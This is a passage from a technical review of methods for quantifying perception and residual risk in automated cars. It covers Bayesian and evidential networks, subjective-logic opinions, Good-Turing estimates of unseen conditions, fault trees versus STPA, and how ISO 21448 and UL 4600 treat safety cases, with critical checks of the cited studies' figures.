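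The more original part of the thesis is a search for conditions that the experts left out. Adee filled the tables from a random 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Suppose the tables give a 2% chance of missing a fully visible car with no reflections, and the lidars miss such a car in the test data. The p-value of that miss is the share of training cases with outcomes at least as improbable. Adee counted outcomes with p-values below 5% as unusual and flagged any scene in which more than 5% of outcomes were unusual.

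On average, the procedure flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, and experts then reviewed the flagged scenes. Among those flagged because of missed cars, they attributed 29 to chance and saw a possible new condition in 33. They named traffic density and vehicle size most often, 20 times each. They also named label errors, which are faults in the data rather than road conditions, eight times.

Adee then added some of the candidates to the network and counted the flagged scenes again:

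| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed cars | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving) affects missed cars | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Road type affects missed cars | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects missed cars | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

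Traffic density was a confounder because it influences both occlusion and missed cars. In one cell, the lidars missed 79% of the largely hidden cars. After Adee removed the influence of traffic density, the effect of occlusion was 95%. An engineer with a limit of 80% would have accepted the first figure and rejected the second. Both figures call for some caution, because the cell is 30 to 40 metres to the side of the car and Adee's maps have empty cells towards the sides, so it may contain few cars.

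The search found a condition that was in the data but missing from the network. Adee could test traffic density because someone had already labelled it, but he had no labels for some other candidates, such as cars loaded on a trailer. His method assumes that a new condition has left traces in the recordings, so it would not find one that was never recorded, such as a kangaroo on a European motorway. He also acknowledges that his training and test data came from the same places and times, which makes the results look more accurate than they are.

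### Simulated evidence for a cyclist in fog

Patel and Jung use belief masses for their scenario of a lidar facing a cyclist and a truck in fog. They list eleven sources of uncertainty, from rain intensity to the quality of the neural network's training, and derive masses for the four detection outcomes from simulation data. They combine the sources with Yager's rule, which moves conflicting mass to the whole frame of discernment.

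The paper ranks the sources in two ways. The first ranking uses the gap between plausibility and belief, and gives rain, lidar performance and surface type a high impact, and fog density and the scattering of the laser signal a low one. The second uses how much belief and plausibility vary between conditions, and puts scattering at the top, together with rain. Both rankings can be correct, since a source may leave little doubt under any one condition and still change the result a great deal between conditions. But an engineer with time to investigate only one source needs to know which ranking to follow, and the paper's suggestions rely on the second without explaining why.

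The first ranking has another problem, because Yager's rule can create a gap between belief and plausibility even when no knowledge is missing. Suppose two sources each give "detects the cyclist" a mass of 0.7 and "misses an object" a mass of 0.3. They agree completely, and neither is vague. Multiplying their masses gives 0.49 for detection, 0.09 for a miss, and 0.42 for the contradictory combinations. The rule moves the 0.42 to the whole frame, so detection gets a belief of 0.49 and a plausibility of 0.91. "Detects a truck" gets a plausibility of 0.42, although neither source supports it.

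Patel and Jung acknowledge that their masses are partly subjective and that their conclusions are sensitive to the choice of combination rule. They leave a comparison with real-world data to future work.

### Fault trees converted into networks

Two studies from the University of Ottawa used precise probabilities. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) built a fault tree with a collision as the top event and 29 basic events, including sensor failures, misclassified objects, brake failures, bad weather and cyberattacks. They set the total failure rate at 100 FIT (100 failures per billion hours), a target that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures. Over 10,000 hours, this gives a collision probability of 1 − e^(−0.001) ≈ 0.001. They divided the 100 FIT among the basic events at random and converted the tree into a Bayesian network, which also gave 0.001. This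 result checks only the conversion, because a correctly converted network always gives the same probability as its fault tree.

The paper's main finding is that the perception system contributes most to the risk of collision, with 46.06 of the 100 FIT. (The paper prints 40.06 in one place, but the subsystems add up to 100 only with 46.06.) This finding follows almost entirely from the shape of the tree. Eighteen of the basic events can cause a collision on their own, and eight of these are in the perception system. If all eighteen had the same rate, perception would account for 8/18 of the total, or 44.4 FIT. An analyst who divided perception into four basic events instead of eight would have reached a different conclusion about which subsystem contributes most to the risk.

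The tree also connects the five sensors (camera, lidar, radar, GPS and motion sensor) with an AND gate, so sensor failures matter only if all five fail. At the failure rates in the paper, the probability of that is about 10⁻²¹ if failures are independent. Adding a common cause such as heavy snow when converting the tree to a network could have corrected this, but the model has none.

Dai's (2025) master's thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applies the approach to performance limitations. The top event is now a failure to detect objects correctly, and its ten causes include weather, occlusion, unfamiliar kinds of objects and limits of the sensor-fusion software. Weather and occlusion each have four states, with arrows to missed objects. Some of the probabilities came from running the PointPillars detector on KITTI, a public collection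 of driving recordings, but Dai says that most of the tables came from experts' assumptions or hypothetical rates.

When the network is told that detection has failed, the probabilities of the causes rise:

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.5% | 58.7% |
| Weather | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Limits of sensor fusion | 18.0% | 23.9% |
| Missed objects | 12.8% | 17.3% |

Dai concludes that weather and occlusion are the most significant contributors, but they were already the most probable causes before the failure. Given the failure, their probabilities rose by only about a fifth in relative terms, whereas those of sensor fusion limits and missed objects rose by about a third.

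The starting values are harder to accept. In the fault tree, either bad weather or occlusion is enough to make detection fail. If the two are independent, detection fails in at least 1 − 0.622 × 0.505 ≈ 69% of cases, which is too often for a usable detector. More plausibly, 37.8% is the share of time with poor weather, most of which does not stop detection. In that case, the probability of failure given poor weather should be well below 1. A Bayesian network can include this probability, but it has to be measured.

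### Counting detections in each situation

A study from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems does start from measurements. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, suppose that a detector runs in "shadow mode", processing the car's camera pictures without controlling the car. Every object it finds or misses adds to the evidence. Their method keeps a separate record for each situation, such as clear weather in daytime or fog at dawn, instead of one overall success rate.

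It stores each record as an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang developed from probability and evidence theory. An opinion about whether the detector works consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. From r successes and s failures, the method calculates

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a constant that sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty u, and is 2 for a yes/no question. With no observations, u is 1. The expected success rate is b + a × u, where a is the rate to assume without evidence, usually 0.5.

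The researchers trained a detector called YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving pictures, and tested it on pictures that they had kept aside. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
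| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, belief is 5/24, uncertainty is 2/24, and the expected rate is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. This low rate barely affects the pooled figure of 0.653 because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in such pictures. The pooled figure depends on the mix of situations in the data set. If fog at dawn or dusk made up 5% of encounters and the pooled rate held for the rest, the detector would find 63% of people overall.

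This needs no new calculus. The researchers themselves say that the opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing an uncertain probability. Its two parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, which here are 6 and 18. Anyone who knows a and W can convert the opinion to the distribution and back. The formula above also gives the 1/1002 in the framework for BMW's system, although that framework doesn't use subjective logic. The researchers say their contribution is the way the method fits into a safety argument, not a new theory.

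The Beta distribution is also easier to interpret. For the fog result, it gives a 95% probability that the true proportion of people the detector finds is between about 10% and 44%. An engineer used to evidence theory might read the belief (20.8%) and the belief plus the uncertainty (29.2%) as the limits of that proportion, but under the Beta distribution there is only about a 36% chance that it lies between them.

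The mismatch grows with the amount of data, because u shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations, while the standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to its square root. For the pooled result, u is 0.00008 and the standard error is 0.003. Uncertainty in subjective logic measures how little evidence there is and is not a margin of error.

The u in an opinion also differs from the share of inconclusive tests in the earlier brake sensor example, where 4% of the sensors gave no clear result. That share might stay at 4% after a million tests, whereas u falls towards zero as observations accumulate. A network that puts both into one "either" state can't distinguish a need for more tests from a need for a better test.

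Herd and colleagues tested how sensitive the results are to *a*. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283 but leaves the estimate for clear days at 0.650. In another case, the data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The plain success rate would be 0%, whereas the opinion has an uncertainty of 0.667 and an expected success rate of 0.33.

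Mislabelled situations do more damage. If a tenth of the clear-day observations were recorded as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, and by the formula above its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.004. A poor result would be replaced by a better one that looked well supported. (The paper states that uncertainty increases as mislabelled evidence comes in, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.) When the car can't identify the situation with certainty, the method splits each observation. A miss in conditions that are 80% likely to be rain adds 0.8 to the misses for rain and the remaining 0.2 to the misses for other situations.

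The figures are miss rates per person in a picture, and many of the people the detector missed may have been far away or mostly hidden, so the figures can't be read as the chance of failing to see someone in the car's path. Several of the 22 people in fog may also be in the same picture, which would make the sample effectively smaller than 22. The researchers acknowledge that their overall estimate does not cover situations that are not on the list.

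### Estimating how much remains unseen

That blindness is where the "unknown" state needs a number, and statistics does offer a way to estimate one. The Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared in a sample. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* gives the general formula. A type that has appeared r times receives an adjusted count of

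r* = (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ

where Nᵣ is the number of types that have appeared exactly r times. For types that have never appeared, r is 0, and the adjusted count is N₁ / N₀. Multiplying by the N₀ unseen types and dividing by the N observations leaves

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

The unknown N₀ cancels out, so only the types seen exactly once matter. If a test fleet records 10,000 encounters with objects and 12 types appear only once, the estimate is 12 / 10,000 = 0.0012.

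If we remove each of the 10,000 encounters from the sample in turn, the other 9,999 contain no object of the same kind in exactly 12 cases. So 12 in 10,000 is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next encounter will involve a kind of object not in the sample.

An analyst could use 0.0012 in place of the guessed 0.1 for unknown objects in Gansch and Adee's camera example.

The estimate depends on assumptions that driving data tend to violate. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets out the method for separate draws from one fixed distribution. Consecutive pictures from a car are not separate draws. A single deer may appear in 200 of them, so the analyst has to count encounters instead of pictures. Roads also change, and the estimate from a fleet that drives only in Germany applies only to Germany, so the 0.0012 does not cover animals found only elsewhere,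 such as kangaroos.

The estimate depends just as much on how finely the analyst divides the types. Recording foxes, badgers and llamas separately, instead of all as "animal", will produce more types that appear only once and so raise the estimate, though the roads are the same. Ready-made data sets are usually no help, because their labels come from a fixed list. BDD100K has ten classes, each with many examples, so no class appears only once and the estimate is zero. Somebody has to go through the recordings and name the things that the list leaves out.

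Good-Turing estimation is weak when there are few types, even if its assumptions hold. Suppose fog occurs on 1% of trips. There is about a 5% chance that 300 test trips would meet only dry weather and rain. If they did, and neither type appeared exactly once, Good-Turing would give zero for unseen weather. It would be better to treat "something other than dry or rain" as a single event that has occurred 0 times in 300, which gives 1/302 ≈ 0.0033 by the formula used for the sensors. That is more than the 0.0025 that the earlier fog example required. If 1,000 trips had passed without fog, the likely explanation would be that the fleet drives in summer, which no formula can correct for.

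The Good-Turing estimate at least shows how much data a strong claim would need. An engineer could argue that unlisted objects make up less than one encounter in 100,000 if a million independent recorded encounters included fewer than ten kinds of object that appeared exactly once.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning. It estimates the total probability of conditions that appear in the data fewer than a set number of times, so a condition with three examples can count as poorly covered. By that standard, fog at dawn or dusk would be a blind spot of YOLOv12. The paper applies the method to sensing on small devices, and published uses on driving data are hard to find.

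### No comparison with accidents or field failures

None of these trials has checked its predictions against accidents or failures in the field. Adee compared a network with held-out recordings from the same drives, and Herd and colleagues tested a detector on benchmark images. Patel and Jung used simulated evidence, and the two Ottawa studies used mostly random or assumed rates. The trials show that engineers can build such models and get results from them, but not that a car which looks safer in the model is safer on the road.

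Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, use evidence theory to express doubts about the claims in a safety argument, and derive from these doubts a set of indicators to monitor while the cars are in use. They demonstrate the design of these indicators on a system that helps with construction zones, but do not compare predicted and observed failures.

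A company could test its model without waiting for accidents. It could write down the range the model predicts for each situation, collect another season of recordings, and count how often the later results fall inside. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the same 22 observations give a range of 10% to 44% with the Beta distribution, but 21% to 29% if an engineer treats belief and plausibility as limits. A few hundred more encounters in fog would probably be enough to tell which range was too narrow.

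## Replacing or supplementing fault trees in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. For an automated car, the argument must show that dangerous events will be rare. An evidential network gives an interval for their probability, which may not settle whether the company should release the car.

### When the interval includes the limit

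Suppose a company tolerates at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour, the same figure as the 100 FIT target for hardware failures in ISO 26262. The analysis gives a belief of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and a plausibility of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the masses come from counted events, the company can treat these two values as lower and upper limits on the true rate, which may then be anywhere from one-fifth to three times the tolerated rate.

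The cautious choice is to act on the upper limit and hold the car back. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an annex of ISO 21448 that uses similar reasoning. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for nothing, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. In the annex's example, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers set this limit by dividing the distance that all cars drive in a year by the number of such collisions, using the highest estimate of the distance and the lowest estimate of the collisions. With invented figures of 700 to 750 billion kilometres and 250,000 to 300,000 collisions, the system may brake needlessly once in 3 million kilometres. The most lenient estimates would allow it once in 2.3 million.

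Holding a car back can also do harm. Suppose human drivers cause 20 dangerous events in the same 100 million hours. Releasing the car could then cause up to 10 extra events, while holding it back could fail to prevent up to 18. A company that wanted to minimise its largest possible mistake would release the car. Acting on the upper limit also penalises candour, because an engineer who reserves some probability for unknown situations reports a higher limit than one who leaves them out.

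If the company uses the midpoint of the interval, its decision depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint is 16, which is above the limit, so the company would hold the car back. But the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 15, and an engineer could equally well take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is √(2 × 30) ≈ 7.7. The company would then release the car. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either scale. The ordinary midpoint also splits the mass on "either" evenly between "dangerous" and "safe", which is the kind of split that evidence theory is supposed to avoid.

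The interval is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. Suppose the events per 100 million hours have these sources:

| Source of dangerous events | Belief | Plausibility | Upper limit for the car if this source is as rare as its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures | 0.5 | 1 | 29.5 |
| Missed objects in familiar conditions | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Situations missing from the model | 0.5 | 24 | 6.5 |
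| All sources | 2 | 30 | |

Settling the decision would require evidence that reduces the plausibility of the missing situations from 24 to 4. Better data on hardware and familiar conditions can't bring the upper limit below 25.5.

That evidence takes a lot of driving to collect. The annex uses a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. Under this model, a company needs about 30 million hours without a dangerous event to show with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to reach that total. Even a car with a true rate of 2 dangerous events per 100 million hours would have a 45% chance of at least one in those 30 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving and found that all of them have substantial gaps and none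 can fully replace test driving.

### Four ways to deal with uncertainty

Gansch and Adee offer other ways to deal with those 24 events, and they prefer prevention, which keeps uncertainty from arising. Engineers can choose a simple design or restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Suppose unlit country roads make up 5% of the driving hours but account for 21 of the 24 plausible events. A car that does not drive there has an upper limit of about 9.5, just under the limit of 10, without further testing. The company would still need a reason to believe the missing situations are concentrated on those roads. Prevention works against all three kinds of uncertainty, but it makes the car less useful.

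Removal reduces existing uncertainty. Before release, engineers can do this with a safety analysis such as the camera network, which shows them where to gather more data. This suits epistemic uncertainty. For ontological uncertainty, Gansch and Adee recommend removal during use, which means watching the cars on the road and updating them. The drawback is that the public shares the road with these cars while their developers are still discovering what they left out.

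Tolerance keeps the car safe despite the uncertainty that remains. It can come from sensors with overlapping fields of view, or from neural networks that output an estimate of their uncertainty. It suits aleatory uncertainty well, since a second sensor can make up for a random miss by the first. Gansch and Adee are less clear about unforeseen scenarios, writing that a car needs tolerance to cope with them but also that tolerance can hardly deal with ontological uncertainty. Both can be true, since a car that stops for any solid obstacle will stop for a kangaroo but won't necessarily respond correctly to a police officer's hand signal.

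Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, now and in future, but does not reduce it. Gansch and Adee want companies to base release decisions on these estimates, for example by arguing that ontological uncertainty is low enough. The guessed probability of "unknown" matters most in these decisions. In the table, the decision depends almost entirely on the value 24.

### Finding hazards with STPA

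None of these calculations includes a hazard that the analyst hasn't thought of. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, is a method for finding hazards. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that fault trees and similar tools treat accidents as chains of failures. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts list the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

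In the Tempe crash, one control action was "brake". It can be unsafe in several ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The car doesn't brake for someone crossing away from a crosswalk |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The car brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind hits it |
| It happens too late | The software waits for a second before braking |
| It ends too soon | The car releases the brakes when the obstacle's label changes |

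The analysts then ask why the controller might act this way. A controller acts on its process model, its picture of the current situation. In Tempe, the software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions and the operator was looking down, so both process models were wrong. The diagram also includes Uber's managers, who controlled the operators but rarely checked the footage of them. A fault tree can contain all these causes, but the method does not prompt the analyst to look for them.

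STPA gives no probabilities, so an analyst can't compare its result with a limit of 10 events per 100 million hours. In Leveson's approach, risk depends on how well the controls keep the system within safe bounds, not on the probability of failures. The method also relies on people to imagine scenarios, so a team is unlikely to list a hazard it has never heard of, such as a kangaroo on the road.

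The methods complement each other. STPA can identify the hazards, a fault tree can calculate the effect of random hardware failures, and a Bayesian network can represent perception, weather and human attention. Hybrid causal logic is one way to connect the trees and the networks.

Nuclear engineers have done the most to combine STPA with fault trees. Clark (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute found no single method adequate for hazards in digital control systems, and that Sandia responded with a process that uses both STPA and fault trees. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried STPA on a backup cooling system for the refuelling pool, as part of the risk assessment of the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. At Siemens, Zeller, in *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component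 Fault and Deficiency Trees*, keeps the fault tree and adds the weaknesses of algorithms as a second type of cause. This makes performance limitations visible, but does not by itself make the link between cause and effect less rigid.

### Experiments with STPA and fault trees

Few controlled experiments have compared STPA with fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used fault trees for one system, STPA for another, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for the third. FMEA lists the ways each component can fail and works forward to the consequences. The groups had two hours for each task and wrote down the safety requirements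 they found:

| Method | Share of all requirements recorded | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

(The paper's text gives 30%, 60% and 70% as the average shares of types, but its own table shows that these are medians.)

The STPA groups recorded almost twice as many requirements as the fault tree groups and took about a third longer, so they spent less time per requirement. The differences in the first column were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

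Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of the correct answers that someone finds. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, so they seem to be each method's share of one pooled list. They don't show how many requirements all three methods missed, or whether the extra ones a method found were important. The classification of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own book on STPA, which may have favoured her method. There were only three reports per method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis. The task was to find requirements, which is what STPA is for, and didn't include calculating a probability, where the fault tree would have had the advantage.

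Leveson reports a comparison between experts using STPA and experts using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), not fault trees. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its intended value. A HAZOP team examined part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed a requirement for a valve whose absence later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

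This result is impressive, but the comparison used a plant where the HAZOP had already missed an incident, so HAZOP could not come out ahead on that incident. Leveson also acknowledges that published comparisons have weaknesses and says that STPA teams are often inexperienced. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. That study shows that STPA can find real problems, but not that a fault tree would have missed them.

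On this evidence, STPA is probably better than a fault tree at producing a first list of hazards for software, but it is hard to say how much better.

### Fuzzy cause trees and networks that run in the car

Two proposals from 2025 take different positions on the fault tree. One would replace it, and the other starts from it.

Herd, Kreutz and Trapp (2025), in *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees*, say that both fault trees and Bayesian networks reach their limits when many interrelated conditions affect perception. Their cause tree uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. For example, fog with a visibility of 150 metres might be "dense" to degree 0.6. In the fuzzy fault trees described earlier, events are still yes or no and only their probabilities are vague.

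In the most common form of fuzzy logic, AND takes the smaller degree and OR the larger. If the detector fails when dense fog and a distant pedestrian occur together, its degree of failure is 0.3. Fraunhofer IKS's *Fuzzy Cause Tree*, a page presenting the method as a prototype for industry, recommends combining it with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of conditions. The page also says that everyday terms such as "dense" make the models easier for engineers to use.

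The method addresses a weakness of fault trees, since fog comes in degrees. But a degree of 0.3 isn't a probability of 0.3, so a company can't compare it with a limit on dangerous events until it has tested how often the detector misses people at each degree. Under the AND and OR rules above, two mild conditions also never add up to a severe one, which was also a problem with weighted averages. A Bayesian network with five levels of fog can represent the combination, although it needs more numbers. The case against Bayesian networks therefore seems weaker than the case against fault trees.

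The second proposal comes from fortiss, a research institute in Munich. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, object that a safety argument written before release can go out of date as conditions change. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. The method has five steps:

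1. Engineers list what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions that each ability depends on.
2. They trace a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions with a fault tree. Fog, for instance, has five levels, from a visibility of more than 1,610 metres to one below 60 metres.
3. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network.
4. They add variables for the quality of the training data, the adequacy of the tests, and the detector's own uncertainty. They measure the last by running the neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers vary.
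5. While the car drives, its software enters the current weather and light into the network, which returns a confidence score.

The fault tree supplies the structure, and the Bayesian network adds what gates can't represent. The car could slow down or stop when the score drops, which would be a form of tolerance in Gansch and Adee's scheme.

The method is still a proof of concept, and experts supply most of the initial tables. Its measure of data quality is also doubtful. It divides the number of relevant scenarios in the data set by the total number of samples, so a data set with one foggy picture out of 10 scores the same as one with 10,000 out of 100,000. As with any network, omitting a condition such as smoke can also produce a wrong score with low uncertainty.

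### What the standards require

ISO 21448 requires companies to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, to search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and to evaluate known and unknown scenarios. After release, they must check whether their risk estimate was accurate. Betschinske and colleagues list the standard's principles for setting the criteria, including a positive risk balance, which means that the system prevents more harm than it causes.

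The standard is less prescriptive about methods of analysis. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard's list of suggested methods to software that plans a car's path. The list includes analysing boundary values, functional dependencies, common triggering conditions and experience from the field. These entries specify what to examine but not how to represent uncertainty. Cause tree analysis, the adapted fault tree, and STPA are other options. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions, notes that a separate document, SAE J3187, explains how to use STPA for SOTIF.

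*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows one way to follow ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The framework uses language models to generate difficult driving scenarios, runs them in a simulator, and links each result to the safety case claim it supports. These links help an assessor trace the evidence, and they work the same way whether the evidence comes from a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a simulation.

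UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case. It requires some specific documents, such as a log of hazards, but does not prescribe an analysis method. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard's scope statement, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

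Evidence theory is hard to find in published descriptions of the three standards, but nothing in those descriptions rules it out. A company could put a belief interval in a UL 4600 safety case, but it would have to convince the assessor that the interval is meaningful. This is easier with a fault tree, because assessors have seen many of them.

Researchers have also used evidence theory to express confidence in the safety argument itself. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems, notes that these methods, like Bayesian ones, depend on confidence values that someone has to supply. The paper describes four levels of uncertainty. Evidence theory may help at the third, where the evidence for a probability is incomplete. At the fourth, where nobody knows the structure of the situation, the paper relies mainly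 on qualitative judgement.

### Signs of industrial use

Published safety cases that rely on belief masses are also hard to find. The clearest picture of everyday practice in the car industry comes from *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide by the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA). It presents 15 methods, including fault tree analysis, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and SOTIF analysis, but has no entry for Bayesian networks or evidence theory. According to the guide, companies still typically analyse software risks with methods designed for hardware, so even STPA may be less common than its inclusion suggests. Kutej and Rass likewise conclude that practical use of methods for representing uncertainty remains limited in many fields.

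Bayesian networks are closer to industrial use than evidence theory. A contribution to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024), a preview of a safety conference, proposes extending fault trees with Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation to show that an automated car meets a target for tolerable risk.

Companies can also keep the fault tree and give each input a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Slides by Carlson describe a company's fault trees in which each basic event has a histogram of possible failure probabilities, taken from simulated and real data. Software draws values from the histograms and combines them through the tree's AND and OR gates using ordinary probability, which gives a range for the top event. That result feeds into the decision to sign off the system. Engineers also compare the histograms from simulation with those from real driving, and investigate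 first where the two differ most.
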